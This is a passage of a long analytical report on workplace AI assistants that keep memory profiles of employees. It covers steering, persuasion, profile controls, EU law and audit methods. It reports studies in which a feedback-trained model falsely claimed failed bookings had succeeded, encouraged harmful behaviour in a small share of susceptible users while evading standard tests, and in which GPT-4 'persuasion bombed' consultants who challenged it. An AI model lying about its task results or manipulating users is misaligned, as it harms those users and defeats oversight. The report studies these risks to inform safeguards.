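Campaigns the AI wrote alone were much more alike than those people wrote with its help. But compared with generic AI, full personalisation didn't make people's campaigns more distinctive overall. It did so only in the top third by quality, by about 20 points. This result is less reliable than the overall one because personalisation also improved quality, which affected which campaigns reached the top third, so the people compared there were no longer randomly assigned groups. The higher quality counts in favour of personalisation, but the study is only weak evidence that personalisation makes people's work more varied.

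People also bring back some variety on their own. In the two randomised trials of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they worked and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. A firm that wants original ideas might therefore benefit from giving staff time to revise.

Personalisation can narrow what each employee sees and still widen what a team sees. Four colleagues who receive the same list of eight packaging firms know of eight between them, but if each receives a different list of five, with no overlap, they know of 20. The team benefits only if its members share their lists and their profiles differ enough to produce different ones. Four buyers who have all praised the same supplier might get much the same five firms.

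*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that training one model on everybody's combined preferences may suppress differences of opinion, but also that people who rely on personalised systems may lose the shared information they need to disagree productively. It proposes limited personalisation with explicit requirements for diversity. This is sensible, but requiring a system to include more options wouldn't by itself give two colleagues the same account of the facts.

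Whether employees should get different answers therefore depends on the kind of question. If the analyst and her manager each ask how the company could reduce delivery delays, two different lists are probably better than one. But if they ask how reliable supplier A has been, both answers should use the same delivery records and report the same four late deliveries. If one answer mentions all four and the other describes A as generally dependable, they may spend the meeting arguing about A's reliability without realising that they have read different evidence.

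## Can an assistant steer an employee without the employee noticing?

If the procurement analyst recommends supplier A and her manager asks why, she will probably say that A replies quickly and delivered a rushed order on time. She is unlikely to add that her assistant listed A first and had already filled in A's name on the renewal form. She may not know whether the order of the list or the pre-filled form affected her choice, and her manager can't find out by asking her.

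### Informing, persuading, manipulating and steering

An assistant informs the analyst when it gives her the relevant facts, whichever supplier they favour. It persuades her when it openly argues for a conclusion, for example that supplier A is worth a higher price because the company often places rushed orders. She can disagree with the argument because she can see it.

Manipulation bypasses an employee's judgment. If an assistant falsely told her that an offer expires tonight, the pressure would work only until she found out. Steering doesn't have to be intentional, so listing an option first can count as steering even if nobody wanted her to choose it.

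These categories overlap, since an argument made entirely of true facts can still mislead if the facts all favor one side. A rough test is whether the influence would persist if the assistant explained it. Suppose the assistant told an employee, "I listed A first because you have praised it." If she then looked harder at B, she had been relying partly on the order instead of her own judgment.

It also matters whose aim the influence serves. The assistant might favour A because the analyst gives higher ratings to comparisons that A wins. Her employer, wanting fewer suppliers, might have told the assistant to prefer existing ones. The assistant's vendor might want her to keep using the product, and she may be more likely to if its comparisons please her. Or A might have paid for prominent placement, or filled its website with text written for AI agents. The comparison could read the same in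 all four cases, so she can't tell from the text whose aim it serves.

### How a comparison can tilt

Suppose A and B each made 100 deliveries last year. A was late four times and B three times. The assistant could favour A without writing anything false:

| Mechanism | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Selection | It reports only the past six months, which leaves out most of A's late deliveries. |
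| Order | It describes A first and in full, then compares the others with A. |
| Defaults | It opens the renewal form with A's name and a three-year term already filled in. |
| Framing | It writes that A was "on time for 96% of deliveries" and that B was "late three times". |
| Suggested wording | When she types "I compared all three and", it offers "A remains the safest choice". |

The framing makes A sound more reliable to the employee, although B has the better record. The default instead makes A easier to choose, because she can choose A by doing nothing but has to delete its name to choose B. Suggested wording influences her most, because a sentence she accepts becomes her own, and she may have to defend it to her manager.

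An assistant may not need these techniques, because an answer alone can change people's minds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of an AI that gave no reasons and had no information about them, and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those where it matched.

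### The answer she never sees

To find out whether her profile changed the comparison of suppliers, the analyst would have to read the version the assistant would have written without it, but the assistant shows her only one version. With a page of search results, she could at least scroll down to the lowest-ranked ones. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that a chatbot's omissions are harder to inspect because it merges its sources into a single account, settles their disagreements and adapts the explanation to the user. The paper is about medical information, but its argument applies equally well to information about suppliers.

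She could ask again in a chat without memory, but she would need many repeats because a model's answers vary by chance even without memory, as the MemBubble tests showed. If A came first in 40 of 50 comparisons with her profile and in 25 of 50 without it, the profile would be the likely cause. That would tell her how the profile usually affects such comparisons, but not whether it changed the one she relied on. Employees won't run this many comparisons for an ordinary request, especially when the answer fits what they already think, but an employer or a vendor could.

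### How training can reward influence

An assistant can learn to steer people even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a developer trains it to earn as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. A user's rating depends on both the answer and what she wants, so the assistant can earn more approval by giving her what she already wants or by getting her to want the answers it gives.

Imagine an assistant that is good at comparing suppliers on speed but poor at comparing them on price. Users who care most about speed approve of its comparisons 80% of the time, and users who care most about price approve 40% of the time. If 30% of users start out caring most about speed, the average is:

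0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Now suppose the assistant happens to open some comparisons with the remark that speed is what usually matters in packaging, and that this raises the share of users who care most about speed to 60%:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

Approval rises by 12 percentage points although the comparisons are no better. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a good rating, so the model would learn to make the remark more often. The ratings can't show whether the remark is sound advice or talks people out of a reasonable concern about price.

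Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training of this kind produces harmful behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

In one of their four settings, which resembles office work, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions an error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as though nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

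In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while it treated everyone else appropriately. Nobody had designed it to personalise its responses in this way. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that hint.

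Harmful behaviour aimed at a small share of users is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and with 2% susceptible users, the scores were the same as the original model's.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

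Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed their ratings to be exploitable. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, small even for 2024. Their experiment is early evidence of what training on user feedback can produce, but it can't show that any workplace product behaves this way. They cite a study from the same period in which Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real people. In that study, models doing lower-stakes tasks learned to mislead the people who evaluated them.

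A milder version of the problem has since appeared in a commercial product, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI thought its use of user feedback might have contributed, but it didn't say that the updated model singled out susceptible users.

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to change real people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used more than 56,000 conversations to build a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For two open models, this increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The study shows that records of past conversations can help a system choose replies for their effect on people, though it doesn't show that models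 learn to persuade by accident, because persuasion was the goal.

### When consultants questioned GPT-4

A study at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests that checking an assistant's work, which employers often assume will catch its mistakes, can give the assistant an opportunity to persuade the person checking. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, describes how consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasion tactics in GPT-4's replies.

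When a consultant questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it added supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it produced apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions led to a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

GPT-4 told consultants things like "You are correct in your assessment" while defending its own recommendation. An employee could mistake that agreeable tone for a concession. The tone is consistent with the evidence on sycophancy, although the models in that evidence gave in too easily and GPT-4 kept its position.

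Reports of the sample differ. Walsh reports 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244. Most likely, 244 took part and the researchers concentrated on the 72 who questioned the answers. If so, the study describes what GPT-4 did when challenged, but not how often consultants in general would meet these tactics, since the 72 may have been more sceptical than their colleagues or received worse answers.

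The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its recommendations, as a good human adviser would. The claim that it pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong is more worrying. Walsh describes its tactics in detail but doesn't say how many consultants gave in to them.

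GPT-4 had no stored profiles of the consultants in Walsh's account, so the study provides no evidence about personalisation. But its lesson still applies to the analyst. If she doubts the comparison and asks the assistant to justify it, she may only get a longer case for A. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which for her means opening the delivery records.

### Suggested words and the writer's own views

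An assistant can also influence someone who never asks for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

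A follow-up study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this with another 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 of them wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, these writers' opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone.

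The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the result. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible explanation, which is that people who write with an opinionated assistant evaluate and develop its ideas instead of searching their memory for their own. Someone who rejects every suggestion has still spent time on the assistant's ideas. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism, and that people may also adjust their opinions to match what they have just written.

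In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

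Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. However, warnings have helped in other situations:

- In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.
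- In one experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people sorted patterns with the help of an AI that made a consistent mistake. In a later phase, those who had received no warning misjudged 24% of the patterns of the kind the AI had got wrong. The rate was 15% for people who had received a warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help.

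A warning may work better when people can see whom or what to doubt. Someone in a conversation can discount the other side's arguments, and someone sorting patterns can check each one, but a writer in the middle of a sentence has no separate claim to reject. This is a guess, because the three studies differed in many other ways.

Suggested wording can also affect the reader. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing them. Writers were less willing to accept these two distortions than any others the researchers observed. If the same happens in an office, the analyst's manager could read her AI-assisted email as a firmer endorsement of A than she intended, and stop considering B.

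In the two studies with biased suggestions, the researchers chose the bias in advance, without using a profile of the writer. An assistant that completed the analyst's sentences from her profile would push her in a direction she already leans, which might move her less but would also be harder for her to recognise. The experiments measured opinions on public issues shortly after one writing task, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts or extends to business decisions.

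### Do personal details make persuasion stronger?

The evidence that an assistant is more persuasive when it knows the person it is talking to is weaker than its reputation suggests. The most cited result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

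With the personal facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. But this comparison changes two things at once, the type of opponent and the personal facts. GPT-4 without the facts also did better than the human opponents, by 21.9%, though that difference could be due to chance. To isolate the effect of the facts, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

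1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

The personal facts therefore raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Salvi and colleagues now say they can't conclusively establish an advantage from personalisation in this comparison.

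Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data. They held persuasive conversations about British politics with tens of thousands of people and tested three ways of using personal information:

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| What the model could use | Six demographic facts | The person's opinion and reasons, and in some versions demographic facts |
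| Estimated gain from personalisation | 48.7% higher odds of agreement | 0.43 points on a 100-point scale |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.22 to 0.64 points |

After the correction, the studies may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues' interval is so wide that it includes no benefit, a small benefit and a very large one. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is precise and small, and no method in any of their experiments gained more than one point. The studies use different scales, so their gains can't be compared directly.

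Some real difference between the studies could remain. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of Salvi and colleagues' debates, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more there than in the British conversations, where a model had up to ten turns and could present many arguments.

Instructing a model to provide information appears to have been the more effective approach. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. For one of the models, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. On this evidence, a long comparison full of doubtful statistics in A's favour would probably influence the analyst more than one adapted to her age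 or education. But prompting for information may not always be more persuasive. In a study of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but their results on prompts for information differ from those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

Other studies of personalised messages have produced mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their earlier study, which found no benefit from personalisation, tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that later models might do better. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An assistant with an inaccurate profile of an employee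 may therefore be less persuasive than one with no profile.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, which people can't easily control. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had these signals, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.33 without them. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

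The chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, but only in the conversations with the signals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. In those conversations it also asked fewer questions, and this more assertive style may explain part of the effect. Ratings fell after the researchers disclosed the sensing, but disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have caused the drop. The experiment had only 24 participants, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

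### From a stored note to a decision

For a profile to steer the analyst's choice of supplier, a note about A has to tilt the comparison, the tilted comparison has to change her choice, and she has to overlook the influence. If her approval then goes back into training or memory, the tilt could grow. Researchers have tested these links separately:

| Link | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|
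| A stored note changes the answer | Tests of models with profiles and notes, mostly invented |
| A tilted text changes people's views | Online writing experiments with a bias set in advance |
| People overlook the influence | The same writing experiments |
| Training on approval rewards influence | Simulations with exploitable users |

None of these studies followed an employee from a stored note to a business decision, and their results can't simply be combined. Nobody knows the real rates, but to illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a note biases 30% of relevant comparisons, the bias changes the employee's choice in 10% of those, and the employee overlooks it in 80% of the cases where the choice changes. The note would then change 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.4% of decisions without the employee noticing. One analyst would find a rate that low almost impossible to detect, but in a purchasing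 department that makes 1,000 such decisions a year, it would affect 24 of them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing memory and influence together. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, a summary of a survey they had filled in, or no information about them. At the end, participants thought of unusual uses for a household object with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were impossible.

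People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot wasn't personalised. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake. This result was also exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the non-personalised group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions it was given to personalise may have put people off.

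Repeated use had clearer effects than personalisation. Over the days, people in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to follow its advice. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues studied relationship advice, and their chatbot was not set up to favour one choice over another.

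## Who controls the profile, and which safeguards work?

If a note about supplier A can tilt a comparison, somebody needs to be able to find and remove the note. The procurement analyst controls part of her profile and her employer controls another part, but the vendor decides how much each of them can do.

### What the employee and the employer can change

Microsoft and Anthropic describe these controls for their workplace products:

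| | Microsoft Copilot | Claude on Team and Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at the start | On | Off until an account owner allows it |
| What the employee can see | A list of saved memories, and a summary of other details if she asks | Everything in memory, listed by topic |
| When an administrator turns memory off | Copilot keeps saved memories but stops using them, and deletes details inferred from chats after 30 days | Claude deletes everyone's memories immediately |
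| Employer's access | Administrators can search, export and delete saved memories and details inferred from chats | Owners can't open an employee's memories in the product, but data exports include them |
| Company rules on how long to keep data | Don't apply to memories | Apply, though notes can outlast the conversations they came from |
| Log of changes | None | Shows when an owner turns memory on or off, but not employees' edits |

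The defaults for Claude have an exception. Enterprise customers who still have the older version of its memory start with the organisation-wide switch on.

To remove the note about supplier A in Claude, the analyst would open the topic and edit or delete it. Deleting the conversation in which she praised A would leave the note in place.

How an employee deletes a note in Copilot depends on where the note came from. She can delete a saved memory from a list, but deleting the chat it came from doesn't remove it. If Copilot inferred the note from her chats, it disappears within seven days after she deletes every chat that mentioned the subject. If the note came from her emails, she can ask Copilot to forget it, and Microsoft says Copilot will then stop using it to personalise answers. To delete it herself, she has to turn off the setting that covers everything Copilot has inferred from her chats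 and work content. If she turns the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores what it deleted.

These rules can easily confuse users. Under Bothra's post introducing Copilot's memory, one reader asked how to change or delete other things Copilot had collected about them.

Copilot and Claude both offer temporary chats, which neither use nor update memory. These chats are temporary for the employee and the assistant, but the employer can still access them. Copilot's temporary chats appear in the employer's search tools, as normal chats do. Claude's are included in the organisation's data exports, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days.

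Employers can turn an assistant's memory on or off, but they have less control over what it stores. A Copilot administrator can't restrict the kinds of information the assistant remembers, so a company can't allow notes about formatting, such as bullet points, while forbidding notes about suppliers. The administrator's main switch for turning off memory also disables custom instructions, the only part of the profile that employees write themselves.

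### How a helpful profile can expose an employee

Microsoft gives "skills you want to improve" as an example of something Copilot might remember. If the analyst often asks for help with pricing clauses, Copilot could note this as a skill to improve and give her fuller explanations. A manager deciding on her promotion could also learn from the note that she finds pricing clauses difficult. Employers can look at such notes, but the documentation doesn't cover how often they do.

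Her employer could already search her work email, but the profile condenses a year of messages into a few lines and can contain conclusions that she never wrote down, which may be wrong. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025) describes a feature that summarises a person's communications across several programs. A language model writes the summaries, which may be inaccurate, although each links to its sources.

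The effort of searching for information also protects people. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of a company that sells security for AI agents. Bargury argues that workplace permissions relied on this effort to deter curious people, but an agent can keep searching after a person would give up. Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to open, but many employees can open far more than anyone intended. John's article is about files, but a ready-made profile similarly saves effort for someone who wants to know about a colleague.

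Technical restrictions can fail too. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' own sent and draft folders, despite company rules that should have blocked this.

Better records would make some of these problems easier to investigate but would make others worse. Copilot doesn't log changes to memories, so after a bad contract, nobody could use the log to find out what the analyst's profile contained that day. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would let administrators keep past versions of memories, with release planned for September. Those versions would help an investigator reconstruct the comparison, but they could also include notes that an employee thought she had deleted.

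### What developers allow an employer to do

Employers write their assistant's instructions, so they could try to use the assistant against their staff. Developers set some limits on this in the documents they publish about how they want their models to behave.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

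In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so reveal little about difficult cases. The analyst's comparison is a difficult case, because her experience with A is relevant to the quality of A's service but not to B's prices.

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), barred personalisation from overriding any principle above the level of a "guideline", the document's most flexible kind of rule. OpenAI encouraged administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow this and related principles, but didn't require it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use its own background instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but employers that add their own instructions have made no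 such commitment.

Anthropic trains Claude with an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which distinguishes operators, who build on Claude, from users, who talk to it. Claude should give weight to instructions from both. Operators can restrict how Claude helps users, but they can't direct it against users' basic interests. The constitution also generally ranks honesty and avoiding harm above helpfulness to either group. A purchasing department could therefore have Claude discuss only approved suppliers, but telling it to hide supplier A's late deliveries from the analyst would conflict with those higher priorities.

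Both documents describe intentions, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. The documents also deal mainly with instructions, but a model may favour A in a comparison because the analyst once praised it, without anyone having given an instruction that the model could refuse.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act applies in stages, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed some of them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the changes. These are the dates that matter most for workplace assistants:

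| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including certain uses in employment | 2 December 2027 |

The Act bans manipulation only when several conditions all hold, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. A comparison that favours A because of an old note would rarely meet all these conditions. An employer that had its assistant deceive staff into giving up wages they are owed would come much closer to meeting them.

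The ban on inferring emotions at work applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It would probably cover an office assistant that read employees' heart rates to detect stress, similar to the chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told*, which used heart rate and pupil size. It probably would not cover an assistant that guessed an employee's mood from the wording of her emails.

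High-risk AI systems in employment include those that employers use to decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal, to evaluate performance, or to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits. An assistant that compares suppliers isn't one of these. If the employer used the analyst's profile to decide whether to promote her, the assistant could become high-risk, and from December 2027 the employer would have to inform her beforehand. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities.

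The amended Act also requires employers to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A company could use its AI training to show staff where to find their profiles.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice the Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or personal preferences. A system that infers the analyst's preference for supplier A fits that definition.

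Her employer therefore needs a legal basis for the profile and has to tell her about it. Her consent may not be enough, since an employee often can't refuse freely. She can ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected. Microsoft directs administrators to answer such requests with its search tool for legal investigations, which can also expose her profile. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This restriction generally doesn't apply if a manager reads the profile and then makes the decision, but the other rules still do.

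### Who answers for a tilted comparison?

These rules don't settle who is responsible if the company signs a poor contract. The analyst made the recommendation, her employer left the assistant's memory on, and the vendor built the system that wrote the note.

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, include this problem in a classification of risks from workplace agents. They warn that responsibility can become so spread out that workers can't understand or contest a decision. They used GPT-4o mini to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database. They then added 233 documented incidents and failures and sorted them all into 15 categories. Forty-five workers rated a sample of the scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

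In 1,420 (17%) of the imagined scenarios, all written by one model, workers stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. In about 70% of the scenarios where an agent makes an error, it is assisting a person rather than replacing them. A person who merely approves the result is therefore a weak safeguard. These percentages don't measure how often such things happen at work.

Only eight scenarios involved manipulative behaviour by the agent. This low number is not very reassuring, because a model that generates failure scenarios one task at a time could easily miss influence that builds up over months.

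La Malfa and colleagues recommend that companies give workers a protected right to override an agent and a channel for challenging its decisions. In the analyst's case, a named person would have to investigate her complaint about a comparison. She would also need some evidence that her profile had affected the comparison, which the products' logs don't provide.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

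One safeguard is to let the assistant adapt its layout and tone to the employee, but not its findings. A profile limited to these preferences contains no opinion of supplier A that could tilt a comparison. The analyst can get close to this in Copilot by turning off saved memories, which also turns off inferences from her chats and work content, and writing a custom instruction that asks for bullet points. The Meta study indirectly supports this approach. Its profiles raised inappropriate agreement mainly when they matched the user's claim, so a profile that contains no opinions of suppliers should do less harm. Microsoft Design's *When AI joins the team* also recommends letting users adjust an agent's tone or choose a neutral mode. It draws on the company's own user research but gives no measurements of whether this improves decisions.

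**Using memory only where it is relevant** would keep the benefits of a profile, but models are poor at judging relevance. In tests of memory systems, reminding models to consider relevance helped in some cases and did harm in others. It is safer to decide which notes the model will receive before the request reaches it.

**Separating contexts.** Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, which makes that kind of decision possible. The analyst could open a new project for the contract renewal and add only the quotations and delivery records. Separating work from private life serves a different purpose. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects by default and never saves certain details, such as criminal history or immigration status. This protects her privacy but doesn't improve the comparison, because her praise for A is work information.

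**Inspecting and correcting the profile.** An employee can spot a false note more easily than a misleading one. If the analyst works in Madrid, she will correct a note that she buys for the Berlin office. But she has no reason to object to a true note that she often praises supplier A unless she foresees how it might affect next month's comparison.

The dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues built shows what the model itself has inferred, which a list of notes doesn't. However, its readings were often wrong, and the test didn't establish whether correcting the readings leads to better work. A simpler improvement would be to show, next to each answer, which notes the software had sent to the model. Claude already links to past chats when it refers to them. A list of the notes sent could be accurate, but it couldn't show which of them had changed the answer.

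**Temporary chats** reliably keep stored notes out of a request, but they don't make the model impartial. In the Meta study, removing the profile would have prevented only about a quarter of the inappropriate agreement (roughly 7 of every 29 cases). The analyst can also bring the bias back by asking a leading question.

**Asking for the opposing case.** The same study supports inviting criticism in general, but it didn't test asking for the case against a user's favourite. The wording matters, since asking "Are you sure?" made answers worse in MemSyco-Bench. The analyst might ask, "Using only the quotations and delivery records, what is the best case for B?"

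This method can also mislead, because an assistant can write a persuasive case for a bad supplier, and two arguments of equal length can make an easy choice look close. It is most useful for finding facts that the first answer left out, which she can then check in the records.

Microsoft Design also advises requiring human confirmation before an agent takes high-impact actions. This would stop an agent from sending an order to A without the analyst's knowledge, but it wouldn't help if the analyst confirmed the order because of a biased comparison.

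### A simple audit

Because a model's answers vary by chance, a single rerun without the profile proves little. A company could learn more by running 200 requests with and without it:

1. Choose requests where a profile could plausibly matter, such as comparisons and recommendations. Decide in advance what counts as a conclusion, for example the recommended option, the main figures and any fact that could change the decision.
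2. Run each request with the employee's profile and again without it, using the same model, documents and company instructions. Then run it without the profile once more, to see how much answers vary by chance.
3. Put all the answers into the same plain format, and have someone who doesn't know which ones used the profile compare them.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | With profile compared with without | Two runs without profile |
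|---|---|---|
| Little or no change | 40 | 70 |
| Only the wording changed | 136 | 120 |
| The conclusion changed | 24 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The profile changed the conclusion in at most 12% of cases, and chance alone changes it in about 5%. An auditor who counted every difference would report that the profile had changed 160 of 200 answers, or 80%, but most of those differences are harmless and many would have occurred without the profile.

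The auditor should also check the direction of the changes. Suppose an assistant recommends A half the time without the profile and 80% of the time with it. Two answers to the same request would then disagree half the time, whether neither or only one of them used the profile, so counting the changes would miss the shift toward A.

Chance should move conclusions towards the profile's preference about as often as away from it. If 19 of the 24 changed conclusions moved towards it and 5 moved away, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The probability of 19 or more out of 24 is about 0.3%, the same as for getting at least 19 heads in 24 tosses of a coin. The net shift is:

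(19 − 5) / 200 = 7%

With 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 12%. The calculation treats the requests as independent, so 200 requests from one employee would measure the effect of her profile, not of profiles across the company.

Even if none of the 200 conclusions changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000.

The audit would show that the profile changes conclusions, but not that it makes them worse. The analyst's profile might contain the news that A has closed its nearest warehouse, and the answer that used it could be better. To find out, somebody would have to check the 24 changed conclusions against the records. The audit also can't detect a bias that the model has with or without a profile, and it doesn't measure whether employees act on what they read.

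If the company gives both versions the same documents, the test misses any effect of the profile on the search. Letting each version search for itself would capture that effect, but would make it harder for the auditor to tell where a difference came from.

### What the safeguards cost

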